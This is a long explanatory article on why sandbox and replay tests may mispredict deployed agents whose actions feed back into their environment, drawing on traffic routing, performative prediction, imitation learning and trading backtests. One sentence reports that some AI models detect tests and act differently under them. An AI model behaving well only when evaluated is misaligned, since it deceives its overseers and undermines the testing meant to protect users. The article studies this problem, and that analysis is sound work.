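# Can sandbox testing predict an agent's behavior once its own actions move the environment?

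## What a sandbox test measures and what it holds fixed

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly acts on something outside itself. It may place orders on a stock exchange, choose the next video for a viewer, steer a car, answer customers or edit files on a company's computers. Developers usually test an agent before they release it, mostly on recorded data or in a simulation, where mistakes do little harm. A sandbox test is any such test run apart from the real environment.

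After release, the agent's own actions change what it sees next. The first trades in a large order move the price of the rest. A recommendation changes what the viewer clicks on, and so what the recommender learns about the viewer. A careless edit is still there when the agent reopens the file an hour later. Releasing the agent may therefore end the conditions under which the sandbox test measured it. Researchers in finance, traffic engineering, self-driving cars and language models have encountered this problem, often giving it different names.

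### Agent, environment and feedback

The standard terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. The environment is everything outside the agent. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that defends a computer network. The agent's environment includes the machines, the ordinary users and the attacker. The state is the full condition of the environment at one moment. An agent rarely sees all of it (a single workstation's disk can hold a terabyte), so at each step it receives a partial view, called an observation.

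A policy is the agent's rule for acting. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, write it as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, the probability of action $a_t$ at step $t$ given the history $h_t$ of everything the agent has observed, done and received as reward so far. In an agent built on a language model, the policy is stored in the model's weights, so it stays the same until someone retrains the model. The environment changes according to the transition function $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of the next state given the current state and the agent's action.

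These two rules form a feedback loop. The action changes the state, the changed state produces a new observation, and that observation helps determine the next action. A test contains feedback if and only if $a_t$ affects the next state in that test.

### What can respond to the agent

In a replay test, the agent's actions don't affect its inputs, which come from a record and arrive in the same form and order whatever it does. According to *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), nearly all existing tests of assistants for wearable cameras work this way. A model watches a first-person video filmed earlier, and the video runs on unchanged whatever advice the model gives. Driving researchers call this open-loop testing, as opposed to closed-loop testing, in which the world reacts. *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of highway work zones, illustrates one limitation of replay. The log fixes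 how far the car gets along its route, so the test cannot show whether a driving program gains progress by driving more aggressively.

In a reactive simulator, the next state depends on the agent's actions, but only through the rules that the builders gave it. Some parts can react while others stay fixed. The driving benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025) generates the tested car's view from wherever it has driven, but the other cars follow their recorded tracks and would not brake for it. In InteractiveWorld, a second language model plays the person wearing the camera. It follows the assistant's guidance in a simulated house, and the house changes accordingly. The best of twelve assistants, Claude Fable 5.1, completed 41.7% of the 120 tasks, while the same simulated person completed all of them with a perfect assistant and none without help. But the builders instructed this person to follow the guidance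 rather than any intentions of their own, so the test leaves out reactions such as a real user ignoring a fourth instruction after three bad ones.

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) uses a language model to simulate the environment, based on a reference book compiled from recorded sessions. Across nine environments, agents' actions in this simulator remained valid in the real system more often than actions in simpler simulators of the same type. This is evidence of how well the simulator tracks the consequences of actions, which a replay test does not measure.

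A live trial puts the agent into the real environment but limits its scale or authority. Drivers, traders and customers can respond in ways that a sandbox's builders did not think of.

### A route app on two roads

Suppose a developer tests a route app on yesterday's traffic. Road A takes 20 minutes, plus 1 minute for every 100 cars the app sends there. Road B always takes 30 minutes. The app sends every user to whichever road is faster at the moment. Nobody used the app yesterday, so A takes 20 minutes and B takes 30 all day in the log. The app recommends A every time, and the developer records steady advice and 20-minute trips.

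A takes 21 minutes with 100 users, so the forecast is nearly right. With 1,500 users, A takes 35 minutes, 15 more than forecast, and the advice is bad because each driver would have done better on B.

So far the released app has gone on using old traffic data. Now let it react to live travel times. It compares 35 minutes with 30 and sends all 1,500 users to B. Road A empties and drops back to 20 minutes, so the app sends everyone back to A, which fills up again. The deployed app alternates for as long as people obey it, although its policy is exactly the one the developer tested. (Sending 1,000 cars to A and 500 to B would have given everyone a 30-minute trip.)

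| Users | Road A with all of them on it | Advice with live times | Average trip | Forecast from the log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 21 min | always A | 21 min | 20 min |
| 600 | 26 min | always A | 26 min | 20 min |
| 1,500 | 35 min | A, then B, then A again | 32.5 min | 20 min |

The example is crude because everyone obeys and everyone switches at once. Traffic models with more realistic drivers still produce the swing, but only under some conditions. In *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (Krall, Burg and colleagues, 2021), drivers choose between two roads with some randomness, using travel times that are slightly out of date. The swings die away when the delay is short, but past a critical delay they grow until both roads jam. When the delay is long, averaging the reported times over a longer period or having fewer drivers follow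 the advice can steady the traffic. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) finds that traffic on two parallel highways oscillates endlessly when both are congested, but converges to a stable split when it flows freely. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) cites an observation of such overreaction in real networks with routing apps.

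### Action, rate and outcome

"Does the test predict behavior?" can mean several things, and in the route example the answers differ.

One kind of prediction is which action the agent will take on a given input. If the input lists A at 35 minutes and B at 30, the app recommends B, both before and after release. Feedback cannot make this kind of prediction false while the policy stays fixed. But a test covers only the inputs it includes. Yesterday's log never had A above 30 minutes, so the developer never saw the app recommend B.

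Another target is the rate of a behavior in use, such as the share of the app's advice that favors B. That share was zero in the test and is still zero with 600 users, but it is one half with 1,500. A rate depends on how often each input comes up, which the app itself determines when it has enough users.

The outcome, here the length of a trip, is the most exposed. It is wrong at every number of users, by 1 minute for each 100 of them, long before the advice changes. (This order is a feature of an all-or-nothing policy. An app that shifted its advice gradually as A slowed down would show errors in the rate at small numbers too.)

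A test can measure how each agent acts and still miss the outcome they produce together, as an experiment with language models shows. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of a GPT model commute over two identical roads, each taking 20 minutes plus up to 80 more in proportion to its share of the traffic. An even split gives everyone 60 minutes. In the runs without any traffic report, each copy saw only its own recent roads and travel times, and on average 96% of the copies chose the road that had been less crowded the day before. A tester who questioned the copies one at a time could have measured that rule well. Yet almost the whole population changed roads every morning, and the average trip took 96 minutes, compared with the 60.8 expected if each copy had picked its road by coin toss. The game is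 artificial, and its prompts told every copy to think about how others might react, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. Still, Ezaki and colleagues sensibly conclude that tests of agents sharing a resource should use populations.

Replay tests can predict outcomes, but how well they do so depends largely on what the tester scores. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for driving programs that had both a replay score and a score from a reactive simulator. The traditional replay score measures how far the planned path is from the human driver's path. Across seven programs, its rank correlation with the simulator score was −0.36, too weak to distinguish from chance (a useful error measure would have a strongly negative correlation). A newer replay score checks the planned path for collisions,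 leaving the drivable area and progress, among other things. Its correlation with the simulator score was 0.90 across eight programs. One program, SafeDrive, still fell from third place in replay to fifth in the simulator, because its cautious driving scored well in replay but incurred penalties for slowness in the simulator. These results are evidence against dismissing replay altogether, though they cover few programs and show only that replay can predict rankings in another simulation, not on real roads.

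*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that replay scores a driving program in the situations an expert driver got into, while a closed-loop test scores it in the situations it gets itself into. For example, a program that drifts slightly toward the curb encounters views that no expert's log contains. *LaWanle* (November 2026) still describes a well-documented gap between the two kinds of test, which rank the same programs differently.

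### Footprint

The 100 users and the 1,500 users run the same app on the same roads, but the agent's footprint differs. The footprint is the combined size of the actions of all the agent's copies, relative to the environment they act on. The copies matter because they tend to do the same thing at the same time, as the 50 commuters did.

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, varied footprint directly. They simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome and raised the share of drivers following a navigation service from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. In heavy traffic, low adoption cut carbon dioxide emissions, but at higher adoption the benefit often leveled off and sometimes reversed. In Rome, the best adoption rate was 20% for Bing Maps and 70% for TomTom's eco-routing, and beyond its threshold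 Bing Maps raised emissions to as much as 9.1% above the level with no navigation service. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services still cut emissions by 19 to 22% at 100% adoption. No single footprint is safe in every case, because the response function, the rule by which the environment changes as a result of the agent's actions, differs between cities and between services.

This simulation also held the route advice fixed while the simulated cars slowed one another down. Cornacchia and colleagues had asked the services for routes on future dates, so the advice reflected typical traffic rather than live conditions. It did not change in response to the jams it caused, so the back-and-forth in the route example could not arise.

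Even a single copy of an agent can change much of its own environment. An assistant talking to one customer has almost no effect on the wider world, but it writes about half of the conversation, which is the environment that supplies its next input. Similarly, an agent working alone in a folder changes files that it may later read.

### Other reasons a test can mislead

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define the gap between test and use as the policy's score in simulation minus its score on the same measure in the real environment, $G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$. They group the sources of this gap into four kinds. The agent may observe different things in use, such as typing errors or other languages. It may have a different set of actions to choose from, such as many near-identical tools. The environment may change differently from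 one state to the next. Finally, the reward in the test may leave out things that matter in use, such as delay and fees.

Feedback belongs with the transitions from state to state. A replay test is the extreme case, because the agent's actions have no effect on the transitions. But the fourfold division does not isolate feedback. Liu and colleagues' examples of a transition gap are timeouts and half-finished replies from a service, which can occur whatever the agent did earlier. And in the route example, a faulty transition soon leads to a new observation, because the app observes a 35-minute time for A only after sending the cars there.

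Many large gaps involve no feedback. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which agents received instructions in Chinese instead of English. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and the open model Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. In a typical error, the agent understood the request and picked the right tool, but entered a value in Chinese where the software expected English. This error can occur on the first call, before the agent has changed anything.

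Three other causes are easy to confuse with feedback.

- Overfitting: the agent has learned peculiarities of its test data or simulator. Hicks and colleagues warn of network defenders that exploit artifacts of a cheap simulator, score very well there and behave unpredictably on a real network.
- Outside change: an accident, a strike or roadworks slow road A, and would have done so if nobody had ever released the app.
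- Test recognition: the agent detects that it is in a test and acts differently. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for that report, some models can now do this.

In principle, releasing the route app to a single driver would separate the error due to feedback from other errors. One car adds only a hundredth of a minute to travel time, so the feedback error would nearly disappear. An app overfitted to last month's traffic would still give that driver bad advice, roadworks would still cause delays, and a model that behaves well only under test would still misbehave with one user. This check fails when a single copy already dominates its surroundings, as in a conversation. In that case, a tester has to vary what the agent does and observe what changes.

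### From fixed benchmark to field trial

Developers seldom rely on one kind of test. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, set out a sequence of stages for robots, vehicles and other systems that act on the physical world. Each stage gives up one simplification of the stage before it and takes on a new risk. (They use "sandbox" more broadly, so that it includes supervised trials in the real world.)

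| Stage | What it fixes or newly admits | What testers learn | Risk or limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline benchmark | Fixes observations and scoring | Error estimates | Leaves feedback untested |
| Pure simulation | Admits interaction with a modeled world | How states unfold over time | Errors in the model |
| Software in the loop | Connects the software meant for release to the modeled world | Integration faults | Leaks into real networks |
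| Hardware in the loop | Connects real devices | Timing, response to faults | Physical damage |
| Supervised field trial | Admits real conditions, under restricted authority | Interventions and incidents | Direct harm, loss of privacy |
| Continuous monitoring | Lets deployment conditions change | Drift | Lasting data exposure, late repairs |

The stages in this sequence add realism unevenly. Pure simulation already includes some feedback. The two "in the loop" stages then add production code and actual devices, but most of the agent's surroundings can still be simulated. A route app could pass both after interacting only with simulated drivers. The field trial introduces real reactions, but the restriction on the agent's authority usually also limits its effect on the environment. A trial of the route app with 100 users would correctly show 21-minute trips and steady advice, and the alternation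 would first appear in monitoring after release.

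## The argument that a sandbox cannot predict, premise by premise

The skeptical case against sandbox testing runs as follows.

1. An agent's behavior depends on its inputs.
2. After deployment, its inputs depend on its own actions.
3. The inputs in a sandbox do not respond to the agent, or they respond by a rule that someone fitted to data the agent did not produce.
4. So a sandbox test gives no reliable information about the agent's behavior in deployment.

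The three premises are roughly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The route app is a counterexample. All three premises hold whether one driver uses it or 1,500 do, yet the forecast from the log is almost exact with one driver and far off with 1,500. Its accuracy depends on how much the app's users change the traffic, which none of the premises covers.

### What each premise supports

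The first premise partly helps the tester, because a fixed policy responds to a given input the same way before and after release. For example, the web-browsing benchmark Mind2Web, which Li and colleagues class as an offline environment, shows the agent saved web pages and compares each of its actions with a person's. The results should carry over to the same pages on the live site, but they don't cover the pages the agent would have reached by clicking something else.

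The degree to which the second premise is true varies widely from case to case. A forecast that sets the interest rate on a loan can have a large effect on the forecaster's future inputs, while one that nobody acts on has none.

The third premise is true of replay tests by definition. For reactive simulators it is weaker than it looks, because a rule fitted to other data can still be correct. The mechanics of a robot arm don't depend on which program controls it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that a developer who knows the environment's response well enough to simulate it can train a nearly optimal model without touching the real world. (Economists made a similar reply about public forecasts in the 1950s.)

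Even recorded data can predict real results fairly well if they cover the relevant situations. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, cites a comparison of 15 robot models whose real success rates ranged from 17% to 91%. SoftOPC, a score that testers compute from logged data alone, had a rank correlation of 0.94 with real success. Another offline score, temporal-difference error, reached only 0.48. The SoftOPC result is evidence against the claim that offline tests are uninformative in general, though *Physical AI* still recommends confirming offline results in a closed loop.

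The argument also needs the premise that the environment's response is large enough to change the measured quantity by more than the tester can tolerate. This is an empirical claim that is true in some environments and false in others. Traders, for instance, have measured how far their own orders move prices.

### A model that changes its own data

The theory of performative prediction makes the size of the response explicit. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) starts with a bank that estimates the risk that a borrower will default. If the estimate is high, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction helps to cause the outcome.

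Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that arises once people are using the model with those parameters. It is a response function in which the action is the choice of model. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on a data point $z$, and the performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

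$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

The parameters appear twice, once in the data and once in the loss. A replay test uses the new model in the loss but the old one in the data, so it computes $\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{old}})}\, \ell(z;\theta)$, where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the model in use during the recording. The difference between these two averages is the part of the test's error that comes from feedback.

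There are now two senses in which a model can be the best. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models, with each model judged on the data that it would itself produce. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data from its own deployment:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

The alternative models are all compared on the same data here. A developer who retrains a stable model on fresh data gets the same model back, but another model might have produced different data and done better on it than the stable model does on its own.

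Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts that the chance of heads is $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. The true chance is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\mu$ is the effect of the feature itself and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. Under squared-error loss, the model that best fits data without this influence has $\theta = \mu$, the stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, and the optimal model has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, the three models perform as follows when $X$ is 1.

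| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance once deployed | Loss once deployed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best fit to the old log | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated because a bolder prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which more than makes up for the exaggeration. The model fitted to the old log has a loss of 0.21 in the replay test and 0.194 in use, so the test was too pessimistic. The error that feedback causes in a test is therefore not always in the direction a skeptic expects.

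### Retraining and the size of the response

Developers usually handle shifting data by retraining. A simple case shows when this works. Suppose the average outcome is $10 + \varepsilon \times \text{prediction}$, and the developer always predicts the average of the latest data. Before any deployment, the average is 10.

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, deploying the prediction 10 moves the average to 15. The developer retrains and predicts 15, which moves the average to 17.5. With further retraining, the predictions run 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and approach 20, where $10 + 0.5 \times 20 = 20$. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, they run 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and grow without limit, because each change in the prediction changes the average by 1.2 times as much.

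Perdomo and colleagues prove the general version. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The three symbols have the following meanings.

- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the environment. If two models' parameters differ by some distance, the data distributions that they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance. (The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.)
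- $\gamma$ is the strong convexity of the loss, a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. A sharp minimum holds the best model in place when the data move a little.
- $\beta$ is the smoothness of the loss, an upper limit on how fast its slope changes as the data or the parameters change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so the distance shrinks if this number is below 1. For squared error $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the threshold in the example above is $\varepsilon = 1$. At or above the threshold, retraining may or may not converge. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) found the same threshold for gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the parameters in small steps.

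This condition concerns whether retraining converges, and an accurate first forecast requires a much smaller $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ retraining converges, but the forecast before release is 10, the first outcome is 15 and the final one is 20, so the forecast is only half the final outcome. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the outcomes are 10.1 and then 10.101, so the forecast of 10 is accurate enough for most purposes.

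A prediction can also make itself less accurate. In an example from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, a forecast of a quick trip attracts drivers and slows traffic. Suppose the average outcome is 10 minus half the prediction, and each new prediction equals the last average outcome. Starting from 10, the predictions go to 5, 7.5 and 6.25, and approach 6.67 while alternating above and below it.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyzes this kind of loop for responses of any strength. One remedy is a penalty on large predictions, which in the example means dividing each new prediction by $1 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the size of the penalty. Retraining then converges whenever the response is weaker than $1 + \delta$ in either direction. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$ and $\delta = 0.5$, predictions that would otherwise grow without limit settle at 33.3. The average outcome is then 50,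 so the stable forecast is still far too low. In Hardt's model, the penalized predictions still rank items correctly relative to each other if the response is equally strong for every item. Under that condition, a video platform that penalizes its watch-time predictions this way still ranks videos by their underlying quality.

Hardt also shows how to measure the response. In the unpenalized example, the predictions 10, 15 and 17.5 differ by 5 and then by 2.5, so $\varepsilon = 2.5/5 = 0.5$. The developer can then calculate the stable value of 20 without waiting for it. This takes only two retrainings, but they have to use data from real deployments, and the calculation fails if the environment is also drifting for other reasons.

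### Stability without limits on the response

The condition on $\varepsilon$ excludes abrupt responses, which are common wherever people act on a cutoff. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme case in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. A developer who predicts 1 observes 0, retrains, predicts 0 and observes 1. The predictions keep alternating, as in the route app example, and no stable model exists.

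Two papers from 2026 avoid the problem by letting the developer randomize. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) consider a developer who repeatedly updates and redeploys a model with a no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, whatever data arrive. They prove, without assuming anything about how people respond, that if the developer then makes each prediction with a randomly chosen model from this sequence, the mixture is approximately stable. This is because low regret means that no fixed model would have done noticeably better on the data the sequence produced, which is what stability requires. The result extends to several developers who affect one another's data, and a version of it covers environments still affected by earlier models.

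Their second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), reduces the number of deployments needed to roughly $d \log(1/\tau)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\tau$ is how far from stable the result may be. When $\tau$ is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. A model with 1,000 parameters would still need thousands of deployments, but Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large platform might manage a few dozen a year.

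These results weaken the fear that feedback must end in a runaway loop, but they don't show that a developer's forecast before release will be accurate. A stable model can still be inaccurate. In the cutoff example, a developer who retrains on all the data so far ends up predicting close to one half. Across the whole record, half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so no other fixed prediction would have done better and the mixture is stable. Yet each outcome is either 0 or 1, so every forecast misses by about one half. In some constructed cases, which Farina and Perdomo cite in the first paper, the stable solution has the highest performative risk of all.

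Whether a model is stable also depends on the data that follow its release. Both methods find a stable model by deploying models and observing what people do. The skeptic is right that a developer who doesn't know how people will respond cannot calculate the stable model from the old log.

### When one mistake leads to another

The basic form of performative prediction treats a whole deployment as one action and assumes the environment has no memory. But feedback also occurs within a single task, where errors can build on one another, as when the driving program drifts toward the curb.

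Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get for a program that learns by copying an expert. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of the recorded steps. In a replay test of 100 steps it makes 1 error on average, because the record puts it back on the expert's path after each one. Now let it run by itself, and suppose the first mistake takes it into unfamiliar states where it gets every later step wrong. The chance that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is $1 - 0.99^t$, and adding this up over the 100 steps gives

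$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 37$$

So the agent makes about 37 errors where the replay test found 1. This difference depends heavily on the assumption that the agent never recovers from a mistake. The table shows what happens if it instead has some chance of recovering at each step after a mistake.

| Steps | Errors in replay | Recovers with 50% chance per step | Recovers with 10% chance per step | Never recovers |
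| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.9 | 8.4 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 90 | 901 |

With a 50% chance of recovery, the agent makes about twice as many errors as in replay, and this ratio hardly changes between 100 steps and 1,000. Without recovery, the ratio rises from 5 to 37 to 90.

The general bound is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 e$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a task, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi^*$ is the expert's, $T$ is the number of steps, and $e$ is the agent's error rate on the expert's recorded states. Each step costs between 0 and 1. The square arises because there are $T$ occasions for a first mistake, each with probability of about $e$, and each can spoil up to $T$ steps. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate the bound is 100, meaning that every step could go wrong, so it gives no information there. But nobody can improve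 the formula in general. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that in some problems the extra cost really does grow with the square of the length.

They also prove a better bound for environments where mistakes are easy to undo, $J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uTe'$. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. For a mistake like a wrong turn on a street grid, $u$ is small and doesn't grow with the length of the task, so the bound on the added cost grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$.

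But $e'$ is the error rate in the states that the agent itself gets into, not the error rate from the replay test. An expert may easily restore a deleted file, while an agent that has never encountered a missing file carries on as if it were there. So a tester needs to know whether mistakes are reversible and whether this agent reverses them, and a replay test measures neither.

Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which deals with the agent's half of the problem. The developer lets the agent run, asks the expert what to do in each state the agent reaches, adds the answers to the training data and retrains. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), DAgger is still a standard remedy.

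Later theory suggests that quadratic growth is less common than the worst case implies. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies agents that learn only from recordings of an expert, using a loss that penalizes them for giving the expert's action a low probability. It proves that the total shortfall grows at most in proportion to the length of the task, provided that the expert is deterministic, the type of model can represent the expert's policy, and the agent uses the same parameters at every step. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall relative to the total reward did not grow with length. Because these results are about a training method, a tester can't use them to conclude that a finished agent with a 1% error rate in replay will perform well over 1,000 steps.

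*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) describes tests that replay a fixed record of human behavior to a household robot or similar helper. These tests assume that the person's goals would have been the same whatever the robot did, but in practice the person and the robot adapt to each other. The paper also models a gradual decline in which each error raises the chance of another by a fixed amount. A robot whose error rate starts at 1% and rises by 10 percentage points with each error is wrong at every step after about ten errors.

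Replay tests can also be biased in the opposite direction, understating what an agent would achieve on a real phone. The usual test accepts only the recorded action at each step, but *MobiBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps, found an average of 2.95 valid actions per step. Many of the "errors" in such a test are therefore harmless alternatives.

### Learning the response from logs

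If the missing premise is about the size of the response, the natural remedy is to estimate the response from past data. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when this is possible. It assumes that a prediction affects only the outcome for the person it concerns, not that person's features or anyone else's outcome.

They first calculate how much error ignoring the response adds. Suppose a developer fits a model to data collected while an old predictor was in use, and a new predictor then replaces it. If the outcome shifts by $\alpha$ for each unit of prediction, and $d$ is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the old and new predictions, the average squared error grows by exactly $\alpha^2 d^2$. In the earlier example, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the prediction moves from 0 to 10, so the squared error grows by 25,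 the square of the gap between the forecast of 10 and the outcome of 15. A move from 0 to 2 would have added only 1.

This formula covers the size of the error, which the four-step argument leaves out. The error is zero if the environment doesn't respond or if the new predictor agrees with the old one. So even in a strongly reactive environment, a log from the previous version of a system can be a good guide to a slightly different version. Data the agent didn't produce are a problem only to the extent that the agent acts differently from whatever produced them.

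Estimating $\alpha$ itself is harder. Suppose the old predictor always gave 10 for a certain type of borrower, and the average outcome for that type was 15. The average outcome could be 15 regardless of the prediction, 10 plus half the prediction, or 5 plus the whole prediction. All three rules fit the log, but if the new predictor gives 20, they imply average outcomes of 15, 20 and 25. More data of the same kind would not help, because the old predictor always gave these borrowers 10. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, in general, $\alpha$ cannot be estimated from a deterministic predictor's log unless the developer knows more about the structure of the problem.

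They identify three situations in which the log is enough, as long as it includes the predictions themselves.

- Randomization: the old predictor gave varying predictions to people with the same features, and its range included whatever the new predictor will give them. The developer can then compare like with like. The drawback is that a bank would have to vary interest rates at random.
- A predictor more complex than the world: the outcome depends on the features in a simple way, say along a straight line, while the old predictor followed a curve. Any trace of the curve in the outcomes must have come through the predictions. This requires that the prediction's effect is linear and simply adds to the effect of the features.
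- Discrete predictions: the old predictor sorted people into classes, such as approved and refused. People just above and just below the cutoff are nearly identical, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff reveals the effect of the prediction. If that effect doesn't simply add to the effect of the features, the estimate is good only near the cutoff.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on census income data with simulated responses added. When one of the three conditions held, a model that took the old predictions as an extra input still worked under a very different new predictor. When none held, including the old predictions made the results worse. The test confirms the mathematics, but because the responses were simulated, it is not evidence that real responses meet the conditions.

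Data from existing users can also mislead if those users react to a model differently from the wider population. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which both the sample and the population react. In the worst case, the sample's reactions confirm the model's predictions while the population's reactions defeat them. For example, an app's current users might follow its advice and make it look accurate, while people who join later do the opposite.

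Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise changing a deployed predictor in small steps and using such estimates only for models close to the current one. The further a new model departs from the current one, the more the forecast depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the log.

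## How a trader's own orders move the price

Trading records contain the varied orders a developer needs to learn how prices respond, because thousands of traders have bought and sold the same shares in very different amounts. Researchers have used these records to estimate market impact, the change in price that a trader's own orders cause. If impact follows a stable rule, a developer can add that rule to a test on past prices and correct the test's forecast before release.

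### The order book and the backtest

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book. A limit order specifies a price and a quantity, and stays in the book until someone accepts it. The spread is the gap between the highest waiting offer to buy and the lowest waiting offer to sell. A market order trades at once, first at the best waiting price and then at worse ones as the orders at each price run out.

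Suppose sellers are asking $10.00 for 100 shares, $10.01 for another 200 and $10.02 for 300 more. An agent that buys 400 shares at once pays $10.01 on average, and the cheapest remaining share costs $10.02. In response, some sellers may raise their prices, while others may offer new shares because the price is now higher.

A backtest is a replay test that runs a trading strategy on past prices and adds up the profit. The simplest kind fills every order at the recorded price, so the 400 shares would cost $10.00 each even if the order were for 4 million. A more careful backtest replays the whole order book and charges $10.01 each for the 400 shares. But the recorded traders still don't adjust their prices in response to the agent's orders, as *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) explains. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market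 Order Books* (2026) has the same limitation and describes it as equivalent to assuming that orders have a negligible effect on the market.

According to *LOB-Bench* (2025), that assumption suits small orders with enough time between them, but not large or frequent ones. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) replays S&P 500 futures trading and adds the algorithm's trades to the day's volume. The paper judges this simplification to be mild when the algorithm makes up 4.5% of trading and strained at 6.9%, but it did not measure the effect.

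Backtests also fail for reasons unrelated to price impact. *Inside the Trading Loop* (2026) compares a language-model trader's real account with a replay of the same months. The replay finished 25.8 percentage points ahead, partly because the real account had unfilled orders and leftover holdings. The replay also bought at the day's opening price, even though some of the model's inputs came from later that day. A developer who attributed the whole gap to price impact would overcorrect for it.

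### From a straight line to a square root

Albert Kyle's 1985 model is the classic theory of price impact. In the model, one trader knows what a share is worth, others trade for unrelated reasons, and dealers see only the total of everyone's orders. Heavy net buying suggests the informed trader is buying, so the dealers raise the price by a fixed amount, called Kyle's lambda, for each share of net buying. An order twice as large therefore moves the price twice as far, and the move is permanent because it reflects real information.

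Large orders don't fit this straight line. Big investors usually split a large purchase into many small orders, and researchers call the whole purchase a metaorder. On average, a metaorder moves the price by

$$I = Y\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

where

- $I$ is the relative price change from the start of the metaorder to its end, counted as positive if the price moves in the direction of the order (up for a purchase),
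- $Q$ is the size of the metaorder in shares,
- $V$ is the number of shares that the whole market trades in a day,
- $\sigma$ is the daily volatility, the typical size of a day's price movement,
- $Y$ is a constant without units, commonly about 0.5 according to Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*.

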